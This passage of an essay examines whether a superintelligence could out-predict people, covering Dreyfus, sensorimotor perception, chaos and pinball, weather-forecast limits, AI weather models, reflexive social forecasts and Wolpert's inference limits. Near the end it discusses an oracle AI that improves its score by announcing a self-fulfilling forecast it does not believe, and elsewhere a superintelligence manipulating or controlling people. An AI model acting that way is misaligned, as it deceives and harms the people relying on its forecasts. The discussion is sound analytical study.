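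Dreyfus did better as a critic of the methods of his time. Most researchers then tried to write down what people know as explicit rules. He thought that skilled people mostly don't follow rules, and that knowing how to do something can't be turned into a list of facts. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* uses strawberries to illustrate the difference. Under the older approach, a programmer would tell the machine to look for something red, dimpled and a bit conical. The alternative, which has largely replaced it, is to show the machine many strawberries until it learns to recognise them.

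Dreyfus's second argument was about relevance. Suppose a forecaster working on an election hears that a minister has resigned. The news might affect the forecaster's beliefs about the polls, the coalition talks and the minister's home district, but not thousands of other beliefs. A person sees this at once. A machine that had to check each belief for relevance would never finish, and giving it rules for relevance only raises the question of when each rule applies.

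Neural networks avoid the endless checking, but they may still learn the wrong thing. If every strawberry in the training pictures sits on a white plate, a network may learn to recognise plates. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which Hubert Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, argues that any set of examples can be extended to new cases in many ways. To extend it as people do, a network would have to share their needs, desires and emotions, and have a body that moves and can be hurt like theirs. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Hubert Dreyfus applies the same standard to robots that other researchers had built partly in response to his criticism. He concludes that the robots too responded only to features their designers had fixed in advance, and that a real solution would need a detailed model of a human body and its concerns.

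Language models weaken this argument because they learn from text written by people with bodies. People write mostly about what matters to them, so a model can pick up much of their sense of relevance. It probably picks up less of what nobody bothers to write down, such as how a floorboard feels just before it gives way.

Dreyfus asks what a machine would need to generalise as a human does, but a forecaster has to generalise in a way that fits the world, as AlphaFold did without sharing biologists' sense of relevance. Without a human sense of what matters, a machine might miss things that are obvious to people and notice others that they would ignore. Dreyfus's argument gives a reason to expect trouble in unfamiliar situations, where there are few examples to reveal that the machine has learned the wrong thing, such as the plate instead of the fruit, but it doesn't show that people would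 predict better overall.

### Perceiving as an activity

The case for superhuman perception relied heavily on counting wavelengths, sensors and bits. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave a reason to doubt that such counts are the right way to compare perceivers. In a 1934 book, he described a tick that waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. The tick then lets go, and if it lands on something warm, it looks for a bare patch of skin and feeds. Almost none of the forest's light, colour and birdsong exists for the tick. Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal perceives it. An ear would not enlarge the tick's *Umwelt* unless the sounds affected what the tick did.

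A machine that records everything may not perceive everything it records. Nobody perceives a lorry or an earthquake through a fibre-optic cable until some program connects the cable's readings with it.

Most theories of vision hold that the brain builds a detailed internal picture of the world and that seeing consists of having this picture. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) object that nobody has explained how a picture in the head would produce an experience. They propose that seeing is a way of acting, in which a person explores the surroundings with a practical grasp of how the input changes with each movement. The world itself serves as the picture, because the person can always look again.

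An online summary, *A sensorimotor account of visual consciousness*, gives the example of a straight line. Light-sensitive cells are spread unevenly across the retina, and the connection to the brain distorts the pattern further, so the activity in the brain doesn't look like a line. But if the eye moves along the line, the input stays the same, which would not happen with a curve.

Two kinds of experiment support them. In tests of change blindness, a photograph alternates with an altered copy, separated by a brief blank screen. Something as large as an aeroplane's engine can vanish and reappear for many seconds before viewers notice, which would be odd if they had a full picture in their heads to compare. O'Regan and Noë present change blindness as a prediction of their theory in *What it is like to see* (2001). The second kind of experiment involves sensory substitution. Around 1970, the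 neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita connected a camera to a grid of 400 vibrating points that pressed against a blind person's back. Users felt patterns on their skin when someone else moved the camera, but after some practice controlling it themselves, they began to perceive objects in front of them, even though the signals were of the same kind.

If this is right, the mind in *That Alien Message* that works everything out from three frames of video would be reasoning about a recording, not seeing an apple. The objection is more than verbal, because a perceiver that can't move or touch anything gets less information. A single photograph may not show whether a car is a toy nearby or a real one far away. If the camera moves 10 centimetres to the side, an object 1 metre away shifts by 5.7 degrees and one 10 metres away by 0.6 degrees, so the movement shows which it is.

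Robots meet this part of the objection, since they can move their cameras, push things and learn how their input changes as a result. O'Regan and Noë's example of a device that has mastered such regularities is a missile guidance system, which adjusts its course according to how the target's image changes as it turns. They don't think the missile is conscious, because they say a conscious system must also use what it has mastered in thinking and planning, but a robot could do this too. Their theory therefore seems to make machine perception easier to achieve, as long as the machine isn't a passive observer. A superintelligence in a data centre might get some of the benefits of movement from fixed cameras, because two cameras 10 centimetres apart give the same information about distance as one that moves, but it couldn't use them to turn an object over and see the back.

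A superintelligent AI that far exceeded human prediction and perception might still not experience anything. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) that even complete physical knowledge of a bat's sonar would not tell a person what it is like to perceive by sonar. He argued that imagining oneself with webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic, shows only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. A superintelligence could presumably know far more about bats than any zoologist and still not know what it is like to be one.

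A superintelligent AI could predict where a bat will fly without knowing what it is like to be a bat, which is the kind of knowledge Nagel's argument concerns. Prediction may be harder to separate from knowledge of experience when the subject is a human being. People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and a machine that had never felt shame or hunger couldn't use that method directly. It would have to rely on records of how ashamed or hungry people behave. Whether these records are a good enough substitute is an empirical question, and the answer could vary with the kind of behaviour.

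### Can anyone model a mind or a society?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), the scientist and entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that it is mathematically impossible to build a machine that performs as intelligently as a human being. They say human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. To build a machine with the same ability, engineers would need a mathematical model of that system good enough to run on a computer, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no such model of a complex system is possible.

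In this argument, a "complex" system is one with a constant flow of energy that keeps it from settling down. Its parts and their interactions change over time, and the same part behaves differently in different surroundings. Its past behaviour is therefore not a representative sample of its future behaviour. This is a problem for machine learning, which depends on new cases resembling the training data. Engines and solar systems are simple enough to model well, but on this view minds, conversations and societies are not.

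In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith concluded that machines would not master human language, because each conversation creates its own context as it proceeds. Since then, language models have come into everyday use for open-ended conversation on almost any subject, and they write essays and computer programs and pass professional exams. They make mistakes, some of them strange, but if the impossibility of modelling a speaker's brain prevented machines from holding useful conversations, these systems would not work at all. A defender of the book can say that they imitate conversation without understanding it. This may be true, but it replaces a claim about what machines can do with a claim like Searle's about whether they understand.

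The argument fails because, even if nobody can model the brain, it doesn't follow that nobody can build something that performs as well. Natural selection produced brains without a mathematical model of them. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until its outputs improve, and they often can't explain how the finished network works. A machine also doesn't need to copy the process it predicts. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. MIRI similarly says that advanced AI need not be human-like any more than a jet is bird-like.

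Societies are a harder case because the complex system is itself the thing to be predicted. If its behaviour changes, a forecaster who has learned from the past will be wrong without knowing it. Suppose governments in a certain position used to fall 70% of the time but, because of some new development, now fall 40% of the time. A forecaster who still says 70% adds (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 to their expected Brier score, which is more than the gap between the scores of superforecasters and ordinary volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's first year.

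Human forecasters don't have an exact model of society either, and they too learned from a past that may no longer apply. Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore supports a lasting human lead only if people are better than machines at noticing that the rules have changed. They might be, if they can learn from conversation and common sense what hasn't yet appeared in any data. But a machine that reads far more of today's news might notice first. Some changes may be impossible for anyone to foresee, including those that depend on ideas nobody has had yet, as the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch have argued.

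## What chaos puts beyond any predictor

Landgrebe and Smith count solar systems among the things that are simple enough to model well. But a system can follow simple, fully known rules and still be impossible to predict far ahead. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster with a perfect model will therefore still go wrong eventually, because no measurement of the starting state is exact. If errors grow at a rate *λ*, then after a time *t*

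error = initial error × exp(*λt*).

A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, which happens at

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

In a chaotic system, prediction errors double every 0.69/*λ* units of time, where *λ* is the system's Lyapunov exponent. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double, so astronomers can ignore the chaos when they calculate next century's eclipses.

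The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even much better measurements extend it only modestly. Suppose errors double every day and a forecast is useful until its error is 1,000 times the initial one. The horizon is then about 10 days. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely adds about 10 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds about 20. Computing power isn't in the formula, so more of it helps only if the forecaster uses it to improve the model or the estimate of the starting state.

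### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) analyses an idealised pinball machine with no slope or friction. The ball bounces between three discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, arranged in a triangle with 5-centimetre gaps.

Imagine two balls that approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit its surface at points where the angle differs by at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disc's radius. Reflection doubles this difference. By the time the balls have crossed the gap *L* to the next disc, their paths are at least

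(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = (2 × 5/2) × *d* = 5*d*

apart. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. A measurement 1,000 times finer would add only ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about four bounces.

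Heninger uses Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to conclude that no intelligence could ever predict more than 12 bounces, but the principle would allow about 22. Under it, fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, though this matters much less for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom, and the formula then gives the higher figure. Even 22 bounces is not many, and the vibration of the atoms in the ball and the discs would probably make the prediction fail sooner.

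### From pinball to brains

Heninger and Johnson conclude from cases like this that intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever chaos makes prediction impossible, because planning depends on prediction.

Heninger and Johnson accept that chaos often leaves the statistics predictable. For example, nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but weather records show how often it rains there in July. Chaos pushes the probability with the best expected Brier score towards the long-run average, which a good forecaster can still state correctly. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, or depend on which of several patterns the system fell into at the start. A superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but they argue that it could not recover most of the lost detail.

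Heninger and Johnson apply the argument to brains. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some circumstances. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic noise enough to change what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Chaos might also make a brain much harder to simulate on a computer, because a programmer could not replace a chaotic neuron with a simple model and might have to simulate its proteins, or even their atoms.

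The step from neurons to behaviour is the weakest part of this argument, because chaotic parts can make up a predictable whole. The molecules in a tyre collide chaotically, but the pressure stays steady. Similarly, many people leave for work at the same time every day, even if their neurons behave chaotically.

Commenters on the post added that people are already easy to manipulate. A fraudster doesn't need to predict a victim's exact thoughts, and one who succeeds with only 1% of people can write to 10,000 of them. One commenter did find the argument mildly reassuring, because a manipulator who had to keep correcting for chaos in someone's mind would lose influence if that person went on a retreat without a phone. Another doubted that chaos is an obstacle to building a machine that thinks as well as a person, because a random number generator could supply any randomness that thinking needs.

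Several readers also objected that a limit on prediction might still be far above what people can predict. In pinball, for example, a person who can aim the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, while a machine with atomic precision could predict about four times as many.

### Catching the ball

Heninger himself raises the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others, even though the game is so unpredictable. He answers that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. He takes this as support for his view that players can't perform consistently well where they can't predict.

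His critics think it undermines his argument. The 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches, and it doesn't limit a player's score. A player who catches the ball every few seconds never needs to know where it would have been after 12 bounces.

This is feedback control, which a thermostat also uses. Suppose a device could nudge the pinball after every bounce and correct its path to within 1 millimetre. The error would grow to 5 millimetres by the next disc, and the device would cut it back to 1. It could keep the ball on a chosen path for as long as it had power, whereas without corrections the same 1-millimetre error would ruin a forecast after two bounces. Frequent corrections can therefore make up for poor measurement. A device that could act only on every third bounce would need to be more precise, but an accuracy of a tenth of a millimetre would be enough, because the error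 would reach only 12.5 millimetres between corrections.

Chaos can even make control easier, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that uses this. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles. The system would repeat a cycle forever if it were exactly on it, but the slightest error pushes it away. The controller chooses a cycle and waits for the system to come close to it. It then makes a small change to an adjustable setting to bring the system back towards the cycle, and makes a new correction each time around.

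Suppose the insects on an island follow the rule

next year's population = 3.9 × *x* × (1 − *x*),

where *x* is this year's population as a share of the most the island could ever hold. This rule is chaotic. A population of exactly 0.7436 would stay the same forever, but any small departure from that level nearly doubles each year. If the population wanders to 0.7446, a keeper who raises the 3.9 to 3.91 for one year, perhaps by putting out a little food, brings it back almost exactly to 0.7436. The keeper has cancelled the error by changing the growth rate by a quarter of one per cent, and doesn't need to know what the population would have been in ten years.

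Experimenters have used the method to steady a laser, an oscillating chemical reaction and a loop of fluid heated from below. It often works slowly, according to *Control Principles of Complex Networks*. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft in orbit. *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) uses control theory to argue that small changes can also steer a chaotic system to a chosen final state.

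All of this requires a controller that can observe the system and act on it repeatedly. If it loses contact, the errors start to grow again, and the horizon formula gives the time until control is lost. A controller may also face opponents who counteract its pushes, or who choose at random so that it can't anticipate them. And control doesn't help a forecaster who only answers questions about events that other people will decide. Chaos is therefore a better argument against superhuman prediction than against superhuman control.

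### The two-week limit

Weather is the best test of these arguments, because it is chaotic and forecasters have checked their predictions every day for decades. The usual estimate is that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Reeves had this kind of limit in mind when he compared most forecasting questions to next month's weather.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the estimate to Jule Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason to expect a limit. Smaller disturbances grow faster, so an error in the position of a single thundercloud grows much faster than one in the position of a storm system a thousand kilometres wide.

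In ordinary chaos, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so there is no absolute limit on how far ahead a forecaster could see. If smaller errors grow faster, each halving adds less time than the one before. Suppose the first adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on. Any number of halvings would then add less than four days in total. Some meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

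Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They used two of the most detailed global models available, one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and one from the United States. In some experiments they ran the same model from two almost identical starting states and measured how quickly the runs diverged. They estimated a limit of about two weeks for the middle latitudes, where most people live. Penn State, where Zhang worked, said that forecasts were already reliable nine or ten days ahead and that new technology might add four or five days over the coming decades.

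That gain assumes a nearly perfect model and an initial error only a tenth of today's, according to *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). The reply responds to the meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh, who had questioned the experiments. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 3.3 halvings, so if that adds five days, each halving adds about a day and a half. Other studies with physics-based models have put the limit somewhat later, at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

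### What AI has added to weather forecasts

Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of physics on a grid that covers the Earth. The new AI models instead learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. A neural network predicts the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its current state, then uses that prediction as the next starting point.

*GraphCast* (2022) introduced a model that predicts ten days of global weather in under a minute. It was significantly more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures than the best conventional system that makes a single forecast. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that AI models now outperform leading physics-based models for up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

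These gains are all within the two-week limit. Forecasters often score a forecast by how well it matches the actual departures from normal for the season, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They usually consider a forecast useful while it scores above 0.6. By this standard, the AI model Pangu-Weather is useful for 9.3 days, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading models for a simulated year. The models did well for up to 15 days, but over longer runs they often became unstable, drifted from realistic conditions or stopped reproducing the seasons.

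Some newer models forecast further ahead by giving up daily detail. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 10,000 years of synthetic weather generated by another AI. It was about as accurate as ECMWF's system at forecasting weeks to months ahead. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a model trained to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A farmer can use these forecasts to learn whether a month is likely to be wetter than usual, but not whether it will rain on a particular day.

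The success of AI weather models is also a reason to be cautious about impossibility arguments. An older estimate held that forecasting weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate applied only to a method that searches the records for a day very similar to today and assumes the same weather will follow, but people mistook it for a limit on every method. Neural networks need only decades of records because they learn general patterns of change.

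### The missing butterfly

In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect by giving it starting states that differed by tiny amounts. In a physics-based model, such differences grow very rapidly at first, but in Pangu-Weather they grew more steadily, doubling about once a day however small they were at the start. The AI model was chaotic, but it lacked the fast early growth on which Lorenz's limit depends. Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and these also reproduced the fast growth poorly, though the test covered only one starting date.

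Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing butterfly effect helps explain why AI models forecast so well. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air, so a model learns only their average effect on larger weather systems, not their rapidly growing errors. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The one-hour version behaved more like the real atmosphere when the researchers disturbed it slightly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

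The one-hour version also has 24 times as many chances a day to make a mistake, so this comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. Hassanzadeh and colleagues got better evidence from a simplified chaotic system with a few slow variables and many fast ones, where they could choose which data to give the AI. An AI trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of an AI given only the slow variables at longer intervals.

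If this is right, a good predictor can do better by ignoring detail, much as a pinball player does better by avoiding the discs. But we can't use a model that lacks the butterfly effect to measure how much that effect limits forecasts of the real atmosphere. Two Pangu-Weather forecasts that start out nearly identical might stay close together for much longer than two nearly identical atmospheres would.

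### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020, two for each day. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually more, up to 14 days. For 61 of the starting times, they went up to 32 days.

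The adjusted starting states cut the average error at ten days by 86%. The forecasts fitted to 32 days stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim concluded that there are starting states from which a model can forecast far beyond two weeks.

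Nobody could have used these forecasts, however, because finding each starting state required data on the weather it was supposed to predict. The pinball example shows why finding a starting state in hindsight is much easier than forecasting. Suppose someone films 12 bounces and then works out where the ball must have started. Each bounce magnifies any difference in starting position fivefold, which ruins forecasts but also means that a film accurate to a centimetre or so can reveal the starting position almost to the width of an atom. No one could have measured it that precisely before the launch.

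On the day of a real forecast, many starting states fit the observations about equally well, and forecasters can tell which was best only from the later weather. The forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather stayed more accurate than ordinary ones until about day 30, beyond the period used to fit them. But a forecaster who had waited 14 days to see that weather could start a new forecast from day 14.

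The adjusted starting states may not be closer to the truth. A wrong starting state can improve a forecast by offsetting GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, at day four, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the difference may come from converting the states between the two models, which use different grids and inputs.

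In a new experiment, described in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the weather that followed. This also cut the error at ten days by 86%, with about 90,000 adjustable numbers in a model that has nearly 37 million. The good fit therefore couldn't show whether the original error had been in the starting state or in the model.

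They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 31%, compared with 79% without this check. They reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21%, up from 14%. Much of the original improvement apparently came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit. They don't know how much of it is overfitting, which means matching the details of one case in ways that don't apply to others.

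How much further ahead a superintelligence could forecast the weather depends partly on this dispute. If Zhang and colleagues are right, even a nearly perfect model with a tenfold better starting estimate of the atmosphere's state would gain only about five days over the forecasts of 2019. Vonich and Hakim suggested in 2025 that small-scale errors might have little effect on large weather systems. If so, and if large-scale errors double about once a day, as they do in GraphCast, a thousandfold better estimate would add ten days. In either case, the superintelligence would need far better measurements of the air, including over the oceans, where instruments are sparse. Researchers could settle the dispute by issuing forecasts for the third and fourth weeks ahead and checking whether they come true.

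## Predicting people who react to predictions

People, unlike storms, often change course when they hear a forecast. If a traffic service warns of a jam on the motorway, some drivers take another road and the jam may never form. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, worried customers may withdraw their money and cause one. Human reactions might therefore limit prediction for reasons unrelated to chaos.

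### A published forecast can still come true

Suppose 60% of a town's drivers would take the motorway tomorrow if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster publishes 60%, some drivers avoid the motorway as a result, and the figure turns out to be too high. If the forecaster had published a lower figure, some of those drivers would have taken the motorway after all, so that forecast might have been wrong too. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani recalled in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this regress had led people to suspect that nobody could publish a correct forecast of social events.

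*The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) answered, with a proof, the worry that people's reactions to a public forecast will always make it wrong. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls in the same year. Both proofs require the predicted quantity to stay within fixed limits and to respond to the forecast continuously, without jumps, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

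Let *p* be the share of drivers that the forecaster announces, and suppose the share who then take the motorway is

0.7 − 0.4*p*.

If the forecaster announces 60%, only 46% of drivers come. If the forecaster announces 46%, about 52% come. But if the forecaster announces 50%, exactly 50% come, because *p* = 0.5 solves the equation *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*.

Such a solution always exists if the two conditions hold. The true share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if it changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal at some forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both proofs use, extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

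The theorem doesn't guarantee that trial and error will find the solution. In the example it would, because each correction shrinks the error to 40% of its previous size. If the true share were 1 − *p*, however, a forecast of 60% would bring 40% of drivers, a forecast of 40% would bring 60%, and the corrections would alternate between the two forever. The forecaster would have to work out the answer, again 50%, before publishing a forecast.

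To do that, the forecaster needs to know how people react, including how many of them believe the forecast. Suppose half the drivers ignore it. The true share is then 0.65 − 0.2*p*, so an announcement of 50% brings 55% of drivers, and the correct announcement is about 54%. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct public forecast may exist even if no forecaster ever has enough information to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

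A superintelligence might be much better than people at learning how a population reacts to forecasts, especially if it published them every day and watched the results. So reacting to forecasts doesn't by itself give people much protection from being predicted.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like the drivers who avoid a jam. Palacio-Vera calls them "hermits", and calls people who copy what they expect others to do "trackers". If all of a bank's customers are trackers and believe the forecaster, a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money would come true, and so would a forecast that nobody will. The forecaster is then choosing the outcome as well as predicting it.

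This also undermines the Brier score, which rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.3 + 0.5*p* when the forecaster announces a chance of *p*. The self-consistent forecast is 60%, which has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 80% and improves the expected score to 0.20 (lower is better). A forecaster who wanted only a good score would announce a certainty they didn't believe in, and would make the run more likely.

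Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study an "oracle" AI that answers questions and tries to get the best score, but whose answers can influence the world. They call a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the oracle believes after making it. In the bank example, only 60% is a fixed point, but the oracle can get a better score under the scoring rule by predicting something else.

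### A person who does the opposite

Suppose Anna drinks either tea or coffee at breakfast and wants to prove a forecaster wrong. If the forecaster gives tea a chance of 50% or more, she has coffee. Otherwise, she has tea. Her behaviour jumps at 50%, so the theorem doesn't apply, and no announcement can be correct. The forecaster can limit the error by saying 50%, but this always scores 0.25, which a forecaster who knew nothing about Anna could also get.

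The share of drivers who take the motorway also changes in jumps, but in a large population the jumps are small. In a town of 50,000 drivers, one person changes the share by only 0.002 percentage points. A correct forecast becomes impossible only if many people switch at once, as they might if they all used a navigation app that avoided the motorway whenever the forecast passed 50%.

Anna's trick also fails if she doesn't know what the forecaster really thinks. The forecaster can announce "tea", then write down "coffee" and seal it in an envelope. The sealed forecast will be right because Anna always does the opposite of what is announced, which also makes her easy to control. Palacio-Vera similarly notes that forecasters who knew exactly how much the public believed them could publish a false forecast and keep a correct one to themselves.

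An AI could prevent people from reacting to its forecasts by keeping them secret, but only as long as its actions didn't reveal them. If it predicted that a company would fail and sold a large number of the company's shares, the price would fall and other traders would react.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover. Anyone who could describe next century's physics in detail would already have discovered it. Popper argued that calculating machines, like scientists, could not predict their own future results.

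The physicist David Deutsch uses a similar argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) to separate prediction from what he calls prophecy, the attempt to know what is not yet knowable. He says that people in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they didn't consider them unlikely. Even a forecaster who deals only in probabilities can't assign one to an event they have never imagined.

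But the argument doesn't apply equally to every predictor. A person who travelled back from today to 1900 could have told people a great deal about the next century, because they would already know that century's ideas. A superintelligence that made discoveries faster than people would be in a similar position. If it had already found a cheap way to make some material, it could estimate when human chemists would find it too, much as a teacher can guess which pupils will solve a problem by the end of the lesson. It could also make the forecast easy by selling the material itself.

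The machine still couldn't predict its own later ideas, or those of an equally fast rival. Popper's argument therefore limits how far ahead a superintelligence could predict in a world full of superintelligences, but it is a much weaker reason to think that people would remain unpredictable to one. A forecaster can often say something useful about a discovery without knowing what it will be, for example that batteries will probably keep getting cheaper.

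### A question that no machine can answer correctly

The physicist David Wolpert proved in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that no device inside the universe can be guaranteed to predict everything about it. His proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum theory or limited computing power.

A simple version uses a machine that lights a lamp at noon for "yes" and leaves it dark for "no". If the question is whether the lamp will be dark at noon, either answer is wrong, because "yes" lights the lamp and "no" leaves it dark.

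Wolpert extends this to questions about the future. Suppose we take every state the universe could be in at noon with the lamp lit, and use the laws of physics to work out the state each would lead to next Tuesday. We then ask the machine whether the universe next Tuesday will be outside this set of later states. If it answers yes, the lamp is lit, so the universe will be inside the set. If it answers no, the lamp is unlit, so the universe will be outside. The machine gives the wrong answer even if someone has programmed the right one into it.

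Wolpert also proved that if two devices can be set up independently, they can't both be guaranteed to infer each other's conclusions. If one device tries to match the other's answer, and the other tries to give the opposite answer to the first, one of them must fail. Two rival superintelligences therefore couldn't each have a foolproof method of predicting the other.

As Wolpert says, these results rule out Laplace's all-knowing intellect, though only "in a limited sense". They don't rule out a machine that predicts far better than people. Wolpert accepts that the limits often don't matter, because we usually care about particular questions, and he shows that for any one question, some possible device would answer it correctly. The proof also concerns guaranteed correctness, so a machine could fail on questions about its own lamp and still have an excellent Brier score on elections.

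### Opponents who toss coins

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If one player decides by tossing a fair coin, the other wins half the time on average, whatever strategy they use. Even a superintelligence could not improve on that average unless it could see how the coin landed.

People are bad at imitating a coin, however. In psychology experiments, people asked to make up a random series of heads and tails usually switch between the two too often. Against someone who switches 60% of the time, a player who always bets on a switch wins 60% of the games. A more careful opponent might find other patterns, such as what the person tends to do after losing twice. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a simple machine that played this game against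 people and won more often than it lost.

People can protect themselves from being predicted by using a real randomiser. If a security guard rolls dice to decide when to patrol, no observer can predict the time from the guard's habits. But this helps only when every option is acceptable. Someone who goes to work on randomly chosen days will soon lose their job. Randomising also doesn't stop an opponent with enough resources from preparing for every option.

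### How predictable is one life?

Most people aren't trying to outwit a forecaster, and never hear what anyone has predicted about them. The best-known test of how predictable they are is the Fragile Families Challenge, the source of the school grades discussed earlier. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child: the child's grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), material hardship, eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*).

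The teams had the 12,942 survey variables for each of 4,242 families. They also saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested their predictions on other families. On the contest's scale, where 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For an event that happens to 10% of families, giving every family a 10% chance has a Brier score of 0.09, and a contest score of 0.05 would improve that only to 0.0855.

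A model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many of the other entries. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth. All the teams did badly on the same few families, and combining their predictions didn't help much.

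Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01.

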